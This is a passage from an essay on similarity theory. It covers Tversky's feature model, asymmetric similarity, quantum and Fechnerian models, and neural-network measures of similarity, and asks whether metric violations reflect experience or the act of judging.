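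Gentner also tested the idea that rare features count for more. She asked 19 people whether "blacksmith repairing horseshoe" was more like "blacksmith having lunch" or "electrician repairing heater". Fifteen chose the electrician, even though repairing is common and blacksmiths are rare. This was a single small test, and one option shared a relation with the original while the other shared an object, so something other than rarity may have decided the result. Poth (2022) argues in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* that the Bayesian account unifies patterns of generalization and complements explanations based on similarity without replacing them.

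### Predicting similarity from listed features

The contrast model is useful for comparing two systems only if researchers can find out what the features are. Tversky tried asking people directly, using 12 vehicles that included a bus, a bicycle, an elevator and a sled. First, 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs from 1 to 20. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. They listed 324 features, of which 100 applied to at least two vehicles and 224 to only one. The airplane had the most, with 71, and the sled the fewest, with 21.

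The table shows how well the lists predicted the average similarity ratings. The first row is for a count of features, and the second is for a measure that takes account of how many people mentioned each one.

| Measure | Correlation with shared features | Correlation with distinctive features | Multiple correlation with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 0.68 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Weighted by mentions | 0.84 | −0.64 | 0.87 |

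A multiple correlation of 0.87 means that the weighted features accounted for about 76% of the variation in similarity. This is strong evidence that features predict similarity, because a separate group listed the features without seeing the ratings. It is weaker evidence for the contrast model's exact formula, which gives a feature the same salience whether it is shared or distinctive. Tversky weighted the two differently. For a shared feature, he multiplied the proportions of people who listed it for each vehicle, then divided by the number of vehicles that had it. For a distinctive feature, he used the proportion alone. The study also treated similarity as symmetric, so it didn't test whether α exceeds β.

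### What a match by features would require

Matching two systems by features could mean at least three things, which a small example can distinguish. Suppose a person represents a robin and a bat as both flying, and a bat and a whale as both being mammals. A machine has responses x, y and z, where x and y share feature p, and y and z share feature q.

The loosest requirement is that both sets of items share features in the same pattern. A researcher tries to pair the items and the features so that an item has a feature exactly when the item's counterpart has the feature's counterpart. Here the bat must correspond to y, but the robin could correspond to either x or z. Like the isometry test, this comparison needs no labels and can allow more than one pairing.

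Requiring matched features to have the same salience can determine which items match. If flight and p each have a salience of 3, and being a mammal and q each have a salience of 1, then flight must match p, and the robin can only match x. If the two systems also have the same θ, α and β, matching pairs of items must have the same similarity in both systems, for each direction of comparison.

Even then, p might be a patch of sky that happens to appear in the pictures of robins and bats, rather than flight. If a match requires the same features, we have to find out what p responds to, for instance by showing the machine a bat indoors. That requirement goes beyond structure, because it depends on how each system's features relate to the world and not only on how its items relate to one another.

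A structural account of experience would need at most the pattern and the weights. But if an experience is fixed by its similarities to other experiences, as Lyre holds, then two systems with the same similarities have the same experiences, whatever features produced those similarities. Matching features would add a requirement that the theory doesn't need. Matching features makes more sense if experiences have parts of their own and similarity results from comparing those parts.

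### Features that come from similarity

The vehicles study collected features and similarity ratings separately, but many researchers derive one from the other. When Tversky estimated the features' saliences from the similarity ratings, the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.94. That increase is weak evidence that the features are right, because the saliences were estimated from the same ratings they were supposed to explain.

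The psychologists Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie inferred the features as well. As Tversky recounts, their program took judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are as abstract numbers and looked for groups of digits that would explain them. Nineteen groups accounted for 95% of the variation. The two with the greatest weight were 2, 4 and 8, which seem to be grouped as powers of two, and 6, 7, 8 and 9, which seem to be grouped as large numbers. Most of the leading groups make sense, but researchers named them only after the program had found them, and the 19 groups were fitted to just 45 pairs of digits. Because these features are inferred from similarity judgments, matching them is largely another way of comparing the similarities.

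*On the similarity of features* (1988) raises a deeper objection, that people identify features by judging similarity. To say that a car and a cart both have wheels, someone must already treat a rubber tire and a wooden disk as the same kind of thing. If so, features can't be defined in advance or independently of context. The objection is persuasive against the claim that features explain similarity without presupposing it. It is weaker against using features for practical comparisons, since people may agree about what has wheels even when they disagree about how similar the vehicles are overall.

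### Different features behind the same similarities

Three items that are all equally similar to one another might share a single feature, or each pair might share a feature that the third item lacks, which requires three features. If only shared features count and each has a salience of 1, every pair has a similarity of 1 in both arrangements. Counting distinctive features as well would lower all three similarities in the second arrangement by the same amount, but this change would not be detectable on a similarity scale with an arbitrary zero point.

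Two people with the same similarity matrix could therefore fail a test of matching features because a researcher chose different features for each. Sattath's theorem shows that the weights are ambiguous too, since the same symmetric similarities can come from a model in which shared features increase similarity or from one in which distinctive features reduce it and shared features have no effect. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by preferring the fewest features, but this selects a convenient description without adding evidence about the features people use. Evidence from outside the ratings, such as lists of features people produce, reduces the ambiguity and does add such evidence.

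### Finding features in a hue

A simple quality like orange lacks the obvious parts that a bus has, but Tversky saw a way to represent such qualities with sets of features. Tones that differ only in loudness can be represented as nested sets, where a louder tone has all the features of a quieter one and some more. Tones that differ only in pitch can be represented as a chain of overlapping sets.

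The same method works for hue. If 12 hues are evenly spaced around a circle and each of 12 features belongs to a different run of six adjacent hues, then every hue has six features, adjacent hues share five, and opposite hues share none. The number of distinctive features is twice the number of steps between two hues, so matching these features would give the same result as matching distances around the circle.

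This construction shows that feature models can handle hue, but its features are ranges of hues, and there is no evidence that anyone notices 12 of them in a color. The construction also makes all hues equally salient, so it doesn't predict the asymmetry that Rosch found between pure red and off-red. A researcher could give pure red an extra feature, but would be adding it because of the asymmetry it is meant to explain. A researcher could also describe orange as partly reddish and partly yellowish. These features are at least familiar, but on Clark's view they are just orange's similarities to red and yellow.

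### Feature comparison inside a neural network

Most neural networks compare items with dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The order of the two lists doesn't affect the result. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) replaces this step with the contrast model. The network learns a bank of features, each a list of numbers like the ones that represent items. An item has a feature if its dot product with the feature is positive, and the size of the product measures how much of the feature it has. The network also learns the contrast model's weights, θ, α and β, so it can represent asymmetric similarity.

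The team mostly measured performance on ordinary machine-learning tasks. In one, they replaced the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the new layer and trained the network to identify bird species. With the rest of the network frozen, the new layer raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the whole network from its existing weights, accuracy was 83.7% with the new layer and 83.6% with the original. The new layer also had more parameters than the original.

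They measured GPT-2, an early language model, by its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some versions used one set of word representations for both reading and predicting text, and others used a separate set for each. When trained from scratch with one set, the best version with the new layers reached a perplexity of 125.9 with 81 million parameters, compared with 136.0 for the original with 124 million. With two sets, the best new version reached 117.6 with 117 million parameters, compared with 134.1 for the original with 163 million. But each of these new versions was the best of more than a hundred settings. When training started from GPT-2's published weights, the new layers lowered perplexity from the original's 34.9 to 32.3 with two sets, but raised it from 20.0 to 20.5 with one.

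The result closest to psychology is that the bird-identification network learned a larger α than β. It gave more weight to features that only the image had than to features that only the learned prototype had. Tversky proposed an asymmetry in this direction, but the network learned it from training to identify birds, and Doumbouya and colleagues did not compare it with human similarity judgments.

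The network also differs from Tversky's model in a way that can reverse the asymmetry. In his model, a shared feature adds the same salience to both items, whereas in the network one item can have more of it than the other. Suppose a has 2 units of a feature that b lacks and 1 unit of a shared feature, while b has 3 units of the shared feature and 1 unit of a feature that a lacks. Item b is more salient overall, 4 to 3, but a has more of its distinctive feature, 2 to 1. Under the measure the team used for images, a larger α then makes a, the less salient item, less similar to b than b is to a.

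*Learning Tversky Similarity* (2020) describes an earlier method that learned the ratio model from labeled pictures. Its features were attributes that came with the pictures, such as a saddle or snow, so the method did not have to infer them from similarity. The ratio model allows asymmetry, but the team trained only symmetric versions because the training data recorded just whether two pictures belonged to the same category.

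### Countries as clouds of phrases

Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, tested a feature-like measure against human ratings. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for 50 phrases describing each country and used BERT, an older language model, to turn each phrase into a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A country was therefore a cloud of 50 points. To get the distance from X to Y, they found the nearest Y phrase to each X phrase and took the largest of these gaps:

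distance from X to Y = max over x in X of [min over y in Y of d(x,y)]

Suppose X has phrases at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and Y has phrases at 0, 1 and 6. Every X phrase has an exact match in Y, so the distance from X to Y is 0. The distance from Y to X is 5, because the phrase at 6 is 5 away from the nearest phrase in X. A country with a narrow range of features is closer to one with a broad range than the reverse, which resembles Tversky's account. However, every country had the same number of phrases, so a prominent country could differ only in how widely its phrases were spread. A single stray phrase can also determine the whole distance.

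The team collected ratings from 198 people, who each judged 19 pairs for similarity and 19 for difference on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of the 167 pairs on the list appeared in both orders, and each ordered pair received about 11 ratings of each kind. The measure predicted the direction and size of people's asymmetries better than a rival model based on word probabilities. It predicted asymmetries best when ChatGPT had listed only the great things about a country, but balanced descriptions predicted overall similarity better.

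That sensitivity to the prompt and the small number of ratings are both reasons for caution. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the difference between two averages of 11 ratings each has a standard error of about 8.5 points. Earlier studies found asymmetries of only 2 or 3% of the scale, so most of the difference measured for any one pair could be noise.

The measure represents asymmetry but always obeys the triangle inequality, since the largest gap from X to Z can't exceed the largest gap from X to Y plus the largest gap from Y to Z. Any violation in the model's predictions must come from a later conversion into similarities. For the multiplicative inequality, Kaushik and Thompson calculated how far the product of two similarities exceeds the third. Their model's values correlated with people's at 0.446, hardly better than the rival's 0.433. Their graph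 labels cases where the product is smaller than the third similarity as violations, but by their own derivation the inequality fails when the product is greater.

### Comparing the dimensions of people and models

Other researchers look for features in large numbers of choices about everyday objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments from AI models about groups of three objects. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reports that the team extracted 66 dimensions from these choices, which correlated strongly with activity in human brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models that process images as well as text made choices more like people's.

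Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared such dimensions between people and VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier. For people, they used 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures, covering 1,854 objects. For the classifier, they generated 20 million choices from its internal responses to 24,102 pictures of the same objects. In each set of three pictures, they treated the pair whose responses had the largest dot product as the most similar, and the remaining picture as the odd one out. They then used the same procedure to reduce each set of choices to a small number of dimensions, such as being food-related, round or green, and gave every object a weight of zero or more on each.

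These dimensions work like features that come in degrees. Two objects are similar if both have high weights on the same dimension, which is close to a contrast model that counts only shared features. But the method cannot represent asymmetry, because choosing the odd one out involves no subject or referent and a dot product is the same in both orders. The same limit applies to the dimensions that Du and colleagues extracted from choices among three objects.

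The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the classifier. The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. Comparing individual dimensions was more informative. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the others correlated less strongly. Most of the human dimensions concerned what objects are, while more of the classifier's concerned how they look. For example, both systems had a dimension that seemed to represent animals, but the classifier's had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh.

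Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of cases, people and the classifier made the same choice based on different dimensions. Comparing only their choices would count these cases as agreement, so comparing features can reveal differences that comparing similarities misses.

Some of the differences could still come from the procedure. The team ran it 32 times and kept the most reproducible result, but always assumed that each object has few dimensions and no negative weights. Other assumptions could divide the same similarities differently. The team got better evidence by altering the color, shape or background of pictures, which mostly changed the classifier's dimensions as expected from their labels. This test doesn't rely on similarity judgments to identify the features, but the team ran it only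 on the classifier.

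## Whether the violations lie in experience or in the act of judging

Two colors could look exactly as far apart as a distance model says, and people could still rate their similarity asymmetrically. A rating comes after an experience, and memory, attention and the wording of the question can all affect it. Tversky's findings therefore count against the isometry test only with the help of a premise that connects judgments to experience:

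1. People's similarity judgments violate the metric axioms.
2. Similarity judgments reveal the structure of experience.
3. Therefore, the structure of experience is not a metric.
4. The isometry test compares metrics, so it misses or distorts part of the structure of experience.

Premise 1 is true of some judgments, although the asymmetries in ratings are small and the apparent triangle violations depend on the linking function. The dispute is mostly about premise 2. The conclusion follows only if judging adds nothing to the experience, because otherwise the violations might come from what it adds. But defenders of the isometry test can't simply reject premise 2, since most of them use similarity judgments to build quality spaces. They have to explain what judging adds and how to remove it. Without that explanation, they have no good reason to keep the data that fit a distance and discount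 the rest.

### A symmetric distance with biases

The prominence model that Johannesson tested, which attributes asymmetry to single items, is a special case of a formula that Holman proposed in 1979. In 1991 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky used the general formula to argue that many asymmetries have this source:

p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)]

Here p(i,j) is the judged similarity of i to j, and s(i,j) is a symmetric similarity, which can be computed from a distance. The bias r(i) applies to i as the first item in the comparison, and c(j) applies to j as the second. F is any increasing function. Suppose red and off-red have a symmetric similarity of 5, red has a bias of 0.5 when it comes second, and all other biases are zero. If F leaves the numbers unchanged, off-red's similarity to red is 5.5 and red's similarity to off-red is 5.

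Tversky's contrast model has the same form if the saliences of features add up. The salience of an item's distinctive features is then its total salience minus that of the shared features, which gives:

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)·f(A∩B) − α·f(A) − β·f(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others belongs to a single item. So even Tversky's explanation of asymmetry requires only that the items differ in salience, not that the relation between two experiences changes with direction.

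Some biases clearly come from the way people respond. In a 1978 experiment by Kornbrot, which Nosofsky reanalyzed, payoffs encouraged people to underestimate how loud sounds were. In the part of the data that Johannesson examined, a model that averaged the two directions had an average relative error of 12.2, compared with 0.17 for his model of symmetric similarity and prominence. The payoffs presumably didn't change how loud the sounds seemed, so an asymmetry this large can arise without a matching asymmetry in experience. But a bias could also be part of experience. Pure red might look more vivid than off-red, and this might raise the ratings. The relations between colors could still be metric, because vividness is a property of individual colors.

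Researchers can test one of the model's predictions without knowing F or any of the biases. The direction of an asymmetry depends only on which item has the larger value of c − r, so asymmetries can't form a cycle. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a. A reliable cycle would show that item biases alone could not explain the asymmetries. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky himself discussed asymmetries that biases cannot describe.

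More than one map can fit the same ratings between different colors, which is a problem for the isometry test. If a researcher lowered both of red's biases by 1 and raised its symmetric similarity to every other color by 1, the predicted ratings between different colors would stay the same, but red would be nearer to everything else on the map. The researcher could choose between the two maps by requiring every item to be equally similar to itself, as the formula that Marjieh and colleagues used does, but then part of minimality is an assumption of the analysis. Researchers also estimate the biases from the ratings that the model has to explain, so a good fit doesn't show where the biases come from.

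### Distance plus crowding

Krumhansl's 1978 model replaces free biases with a property of the space itself, which is how crowded it is around each item:

d′(a,b) = d(a,b) + α·δ(a) + β·δ(b)

The density δ(a) can be the number of items within a fixed radius of a, and the weights α and β apply to the subject and the referent. Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments* why density might stand in for prominence. A prominent item has many features, so it probably shares some with many other items and has more neighbors.

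Suppose China and North Korea are 4 units apart, with a density of 3 around China and 1 around North Korea. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the adjusted distance is 4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 4.5 from North Korea to China and 4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 4.7 from China to North Korea. North Korea is therefore more similar to China than China is to North Korea, as Tversky found.

The original distance d is still a metric, and an isometry test could use it. The adjusted distance also lets self-similarity vary, because the distance from a to itself becomes (α + β)·δ(a). But the density terms can't break the triangle inequality, because a detour through b adds b's density on both legs, while the direct route doesn't add it.

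Density has the advantage that researchers can measure it without looking at the asymmetries, by counting neighbors on a map. But the count depends on which items are on the map, and researchers still have to estimate the weights from the data. Direct tests have mostly contradicted the idea. Experiments with ratings and with discrimination errors found no effect of density on similarity. Density did affect which answer people gave when they had to identify an item, which suggests that it influences the choice of a response more than how similar things seem. Epping and colleagues also see little reason to expect different densities around two colors when both are pure or neither is.

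### Similarity as a sequence of projections

Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood (2013), in *A quantum geometric model of similarity*, give up the idea that each item is a point. As in Yearsley and colleagues' quantum model, a concept can be a line through a common origin, but it can also be a plane or a larger subspace. An arrow of length 1, written ψ, represents what the person is thinking just before the comparison. To find the similarity of a to b, the model projects this arrow onto a's subspace, like a shadow falling at right angles, and then projects the result onto b's. Similarity is the squared length of what remains:

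Sim(a,b) = ‖P_b P_a ψ‖²

P_a and P_b stand for the two projections, and the one written nearest to ψ happens first. Changing their order can change the result.

Suppose a line represents North Korea and a plane represents China, which has the extra dimension because people know more about it. The line rises from the plane at 30 degrees. The starting arrow is neutral, so its projections onto the line and the plane have the same squared length, say 0.44.

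- From North Korea to China, the second projection multiplies 0.44 by cos² 30°, or 0.75, which gives 0.33.
- From China to North Korea, the first projection leaves the arrow somewhere in the plane. If it is 60 degrees away from the line's shadow on the plane, the second projection multiplies 0.44 by 0.75 and by cos² 60°, or 0.25, which gives 0.08.

Thinking about North Korea easily brings China to mind, but someone who starts with China may think of something that has little to do with North Korea.

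The model keeps an ordinary geometric space but does not always give each pair of concepts a single distance. If every concept were a line, an isometry test could compare the angles, but one angle may not be enough for a line and a plane, or for two planes. The number of dimensions is supposed to reflect how much a person knows, and researchers could measure that knowledge separately, for instance by counting the features people list. In the China example, Pothos and colleagues assumed the difference in knowledge instead of measuring it. They left minimality out of the model and attributed violations of minimality to noise, which can give one stimulus slightly different internal representations on two occasions.

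To explain why other countries on the list might affect Austria's similarity to Sweden, the model projects the arrow onto those countries before the comparison. If Poland and Hungary are close together, the arrow loses little length when projected from one onto the other, which raises the similarity. Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2015), in *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model*, admit that this step has "a heuristic feel".

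If a and b are both lines, the formula becomes much simpler:

Sim(a,b) = cos²(angle between a and b) × cos²(angle between ψ and a)

This is a symmetric similarity multiplied by a value for whichever item comes first. If ψ stays the same throughout the experiment, taking logarithms turns the formula into a case of Nosofsky's model. So for simple items such as colors, the choice between biases and projections depends almost entirely on how the starting arrow ψ changes between comparisons.

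### Nine colors, one after another

Epping and colleagues tested the projection model on colors, because people don't know more about one plain color patch than another. They used circles in nine colors evenly spaced in hue. The first circle appeared for 250 milliseconds, followed by a cross alone for another 250, and then the second circle. People rated how similar the first circle was to the second, from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). Each person rated all 81 ordered pairs, including each color with itself, four times.

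The team recruited 45 people and analyzed data from 40. Their ratings were consistent. The median correlation between the two halves of the session ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 across the three versions of the experiment. Six of the 36 pairs of different colors showed a significant effect of order, compared with about two expected by chance. Two were still significant after correction for the number of tests. So there is some asymmetry in color similarity, but most pairs showed no reliable sign of it.

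The team then compared models. It built color maps from the ratings of 10 other people who had seen both colors at once, and used these maps to predict each participant's ratings in the main experiment. The distance model used Shepard's law, and its biased version multiplied each similarity by a value for the second color:

similarity of i to j = β_j · exp(−c·d(i,j))

The projection model represented each color as a line and started from a mixture of the two colors on the screen. In some versions, the team fitted a weight, ω, that set the first color's share of the mixture. The table shows the main results for three-dimensional maps. BIC combines a model's error with a penalty for each fitted parameter, and lower scores are better.

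| Model | Parameters fitted per person | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 767.5 | 279.4 |
| Distance with a bias for each color | 9 | 600.7 | 252.0 |
| Projection, equal weight on both colors | 0 | 1520.9 | 501.0 |
| Projection, fitted weight | 1 | 658.6 | 235.6 |
| Projection, fitted weight and salience | 1 | 659.4 | 236.0 |
| Projection, fitted weight and effect of previous trial | 2 | 650.9 | 237.6 |

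The biased distance model had the lowest error, but the projection model with a fitted weight had the best BIC because it had only one parameter. Most people's fitted weights were near one of the extremes, and most favored the second color. Epping and colleagues concluded that the projection model was better and that attention to the more recent color is important in similarity judgments.

### What the winning model explains

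The winning model can't produce an asymmetry between two colors. Its weight applies to whichever color comes first, so reversing the colors also reverses their weights. If x is the cosine of the angle between the two lines, the model's prediction is:

Sim(first, second) = x² · [√ω + x√(1−ω)]² / [1 + 2x√(ω(1−ω))]

The formula contains only the angle and the weight, which are the same in either order, so it predicts the same similarity for red followed by orange as for orange followed by red. Epping and colleagues list the weight among the mechanisms that could cause order effects, but the weight alone cannot cause this one. The version with salience can produce asymmetries, but it fitted slightly worse.

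The weight does change the curve that links angles to similarity. With all the weight on the first color, similarity is x², and with all of it on the second color, similarity is x⁴, which falls faster as the angle grows. In effect, each participant had their own curve. The distance models lacked this freedom because the team fixed the rate of decay in Shepard's law for everyone. A fairer comparison would let that rate vary between people, which would also take one parameter. Until someone makes that comparison, the 16-point lead in BIC is not evidence that projections explain asymmetry.

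The preference for the second color may also be partly an artifact of how the model combines arrows. In the two-dimensional map, the arrows for blue and light blue point in almost opposite directions. The model normally treats opposite arrows as identical, because it squares the cosine. But when it mixes these two in equal amounts, they nearly cancel out, and the remainder is almost at right angles to both. The model then predicts that blue and light blue look very different. Pairs like this would push the weight toward 0 or 1 regardless of where people directed their attention, and could explain why the equal-weight version did so badly.

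Epping and colleagues also looked for violations of the multiplicative triangle inequality. Participants produced more of them than the model predicted, and the predictions did not match the pattern across colors well. The team argues that no reasonable distance model would predict any violations, but its own distance model does, because converting to the rating scale gives the most dissimilar pair a similarity of exactly 0. Any third color with some similarity to both colors in that pair then causes a violation, because the product of those two similarities is more than 0. These violations therefore can't show which geometry is correct.

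The team estimated each color's salience from how strongly one of the screen's three primary colors dominated it, which gave pure red, green and blue the highest values. Differences in salience correlated at 0.5 with the asymmetries in the ratings, accounting for a quarter of their variation. People tended to rate a pair as more similar when the pure color came first. Tversky's theory predicts the reverse, because the instructions made the first color the subject of the comparison. The musicians' ratings of recorded and synthetic tones showed the same direction as the color ratings, but in studies of faces that Epping and colleagues review, the direction varied between experiments. It is therefore hard to predict an item's bias from its prominence.

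### Could memory explain the asymmetry?

When participants rated the colors, they could see the second but had to remember the first. People may remember pure red more accurately than a color between red and orange. A vague memory tends to make two close colors seem more different, because memory errors add to the apparent gap between them. The pair would then seem more similar when pure red came first, as Epping and colleagues found.

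Another kind of memory error predicts the opposite. If people remember an off-red as redder than it was, it will seem more like pure red when it comes first. Memory is therefore a plausible cause, but researchers can't confirm it from the direction of the asymmetry unless they also measure people's memory errors for the same colors.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the gap between the colors was always 250 milliseconds. One version limited how long the second color stayed on the screen, but this didn't change how long people had to remember the first. Average ratings were similar whether people saw the colors in succession or at once, and the ratings in one task accounted for 90% of the variation in the other. Showing the colors in succession therefore doesn't rearrange the whole color space. But the result is compatible with small asymmetries, and the simultaneous task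 asked how similar the two colors were to each other, without making either one the subject.

If memory causes the asymmetry, experience might still be involved, since remembering a color can also be an experience. But the comparison would then be between a remembered red and a visible orange. A quality space is supposed to represent how red and orange are related when nothing else differs, so its distances could still be symmetric.

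### Replacing similarity judgments with discrimination

In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) rejects both premise 2 and the practice of building quality spaces from similarity judgments. He argues that an experimenter can control which stimulus a person sees but cannot independently check which quality it produces. He also argues that introspection is less reliable than perception, citing experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when matching how colors appeared to them than when matching the colors of the objects. Orange is plainly more similar to red than to green, but he doubts that comparisons of distant qualities have clear answers, such as whether red is more similar to turquoise or to forest green.

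If similarity is a count of just noticeable differences, as Rosenthal proposes, violations in ratings of countries or distant colors are not evidence about mental qualities. This reply is coherent, but it changes what the isometry test compares. Rosenthal accepts that discrimination can be finer than conscious appearance. He describes experiments in which people consciously judged two slightly different colors to be identical, yet performed differently with them in a matching task. Two systems could therefore match in everything they discriminate and still differ in how things consciously seem to them.

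Discrimination isn't always symmetric either. Rosenthal grants that a may be just noticeably different from b when b is not just noticeably different from a. He treats such cases as ordinary irregularities in fine measurement, for which scientists have standard adjustments. That is reasonable for random errors, but the asymmetries in Tversky's letter confusions and in the Morse code data were systematic, so averaging them away would discard a real pattern in the responses.

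### A metric from asymmetric discriminations

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Hans Colonius developed Fechnerian scaling, a method that derives a metric from asymmetric discriminations. It is named after Gustav Fechner, who in the 19th century measured large differences in sensation by adding up small ones. Suppose people see two items, one after the other, and say whether they are the same or different. The table gives invented percentages of "different" answers.

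| Shown first | then a | then b | then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| b | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| c | 90 | 35 | 10 |

The percentages aren't distances. People call a and b different 30% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, and they call b different from itself more often than a. The method turns them into distances in four steps:

1. Check that every item is its own best match. Each number on the diagonal must be the lowest in both its row and its column.
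2. Subtract the diagonal number from the others in its row. The step from a to b is 30 − 10 = 20, and the step from b to a is 45 − 20 = 25. From b to c it is 30, from c to b 25, from a to c 70, and from c to a 80.
3. Find the shortest route in each direction. From a to c, going through b costs 20 + 30 = 50, which is less than 70. From c to a, it costs 25 + 25 = 50, which is less than 80.
4. Add the two directions together. The distances are 45 between a and b, 55 between b and c, and 100 between a and c.

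These distances satisfy every metric axiom. Using the shortest routes guarantees the triangle inequality, and adding the two directions guarantees symmetry. Subtracting along the columns instead of the rows changes the individual steps but not the round-trip totals, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which position is more basic.

The condition in the first step, which Dzhafarov and Colonius call regular minimality, is the part that data can contradict. It is weaker than minimality because it allows items to differ in how often people call them different from themselves. It also allows an item's best match, the one people most often accept as the same, to be a physically different item, as long as the match is mutual. If a's best match is b, and b's is a when the positions are reversed, the researcher can give the two a common label. But if both a and b have b as their best match, no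 relabeling can make the matches mutual, and the method doesn't apply.

Fechnerian scaling shows that asymmetric data don't rule out a metric useful for the isometry test, but not that the asymmetry was an error. In the example, the step from a to b is 20 and the step from b to a is 25. The distance is their sum, 45, which would be the same if the two numbers were swapped. Two systems with opposite asymmetries could therefore pass the test.

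### When a structure belongs to experience

A metric that researchers can calculate from someone's responses may not be part of that person's experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, distinguish between structures that describe experience and structures that belong to it. A metric on color qualities describes them, but so does the metric we get by doubling every distance. Nothing about the experience itself limits these choices, so a researcher could even assign a value to each color, multiply each distance by the values of its two colors, and drop the triangle inequality from the definition if the result violates it.

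Kleiner and Ludwig propose that a structure belongs to experience if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Its items are aspects of experience, such as color qualities.
- For each relation or function in the structure, some aspect of experience changes exactly when a change of experience fails to preserve that relation or function.

They apply the conditions to relative similarity. Suppose a person sees a reference chip and two others, and the left one looks less like the reference than the right one. If the two chips swap colors, the left one looks more like the reference. If both change color but the left one remains less similar, the experience of relative similarity stays the same. This experience changes exactly when the order of similarity does, so the order belongs to experience.

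Kleiner and Ludwig assume that relative similarity is transitive, but they say this is an empirical question. The circular choices that Goldstone and colleagues found are evidence against transitivity when the options are almost equally similar.

A metric requires more than an order. For a particular metric to belong to experience, some aspect of experience would have to correspond to its numbers, and the same metric with every distance doubled would have to meet the conditions separately. If Kleiner is right that nobody experiences two colors as a certain number of steps apart, step 3 of the argument is true even if people's judgments obey all the axioms. An isometry test could still compare useful descriptions of experience, but a small numerical mismatch need not correspond to anything the person feels.

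The same standard applies to asymmetry. Experience is asymmetric only if someone experiences orange as more similar to red than red is to orange, and this experience changes when the two colors exchange roles. An average rating that depends on the order of the question isn't enough to show this. When someone sees both colors at once, it is not obvious that they have any such experience.

### If judging changes the experience

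The accounts so far assume that a color experience has a definite quality whether or not anyone judges it. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a sunset. The paper proposes that attending to a quality or reporting it can change it, so researchers should describe qualia with the mathematics physicists use for measurements that disturb what they measure. Sensory input and attention form a state, which determines only the probability of each report. For example, a weak, briefly visible pattern might have a 70% probability of looking "faint" under one instruction about where to attend. Like the projection model, the hypothesis does not depend on quantum physics in the brain.

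Tsuchiya and colleagues suspect that some qualia have no definite value until someone attends to them or reports them. This differs from noise, where a quality is definite but people report it inaccurately. A researcher can represent a noisy quality as a cloud of points instead of a single point. Ashby and Perrin did something similar in 1988, when they explained asymmetry by letting some items have more variable percepts than others. But a cloud of definite points can't represent a quality that has no definite value before it is attended to or reported.

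If they are right, there is no simple answer to whether a violation lies in experience or in judging. Judging red first might change what orange is like, and an asymmetric rating would then correctly report an asymmetric pair of experiences. Premise 2 would still be false as the argument uses it, because the judgment would have helped produce the structure it reveals. Anyone running an isometry test would have to specify what each system was perceiving and attending to.

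The evidence for this is thin so far. Tsuchiya and colleagues propose looking for order effects, but memory, adaptation and shifts of attention can produce those even if every quality is definite. They also propose testing Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly the results of separate measurements can be correlated if each result had a definite value in advance. The test is convincing only if one measurement doesn't influence the other, which is hard to guarantee when both happen in the same brain. The color experiment, which Tsuchiya and Pothos also worked on, doesn't support the idea either. Its best model has no asymmetry between the two orders, and adding an effect of the previous trial didn't improve the BIC.

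### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could distinguish most of these explanations by having the same people judge the same colors in several ways. In one condition, both colors would stay on the screen and the question would make one of them the subject. In another, the colors would appear one after the other, either a quarter of a second or several seconds apart, and the question would be a neutral one about how similar they are to each other. After some trials, participants would adjust a third patch until it matched one of the colors. On half of these trials they would judge similarity first, and on the other half they would only look at the colors for the same length of time.

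| Source of the asymmetry | Both visible, directed question | In succession, neutral question | Matching after a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the sentence | asymmetry | no asymmetry | same as after looking |
| Memory for the first color | no asymmetry | asymmetry that changes with the gap | same as after looking |
| Stable asymmetry between the colors | asymmetry | same asymmetry at both gaps | same as after looking |
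| Judging changes the quality | asymmetry possible | asymmetry possible | different from after looking |

The matching task matters most for the quantum-like hypothesis, because the other explanations give no reason for a similarity judgment to change the color that people choose as a match. Even a positive result would need a check on attention, since people may look at colors more carefully when comparing them. If the asymmetry proved stable, the next step would be to look for circles among three or more colors, which item biases cannot produce. Without circles, the asymmetry might come from response bias or from the vividness of single colors, and either would be compatible with an underlying symmetric distance.

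The experiment would have to be large. An asymmetry of 3% of the scale, similar to those in the country and animal ratings, is about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Detecting it in one pair of colors 80% of the time would take about 200 people, if the gap between a person's average ratings in the two orders has a standard deviation of 1 point. That is five times as many people as Epping and colleagues analyzed.

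## Similarity measured inside machines and in their answers

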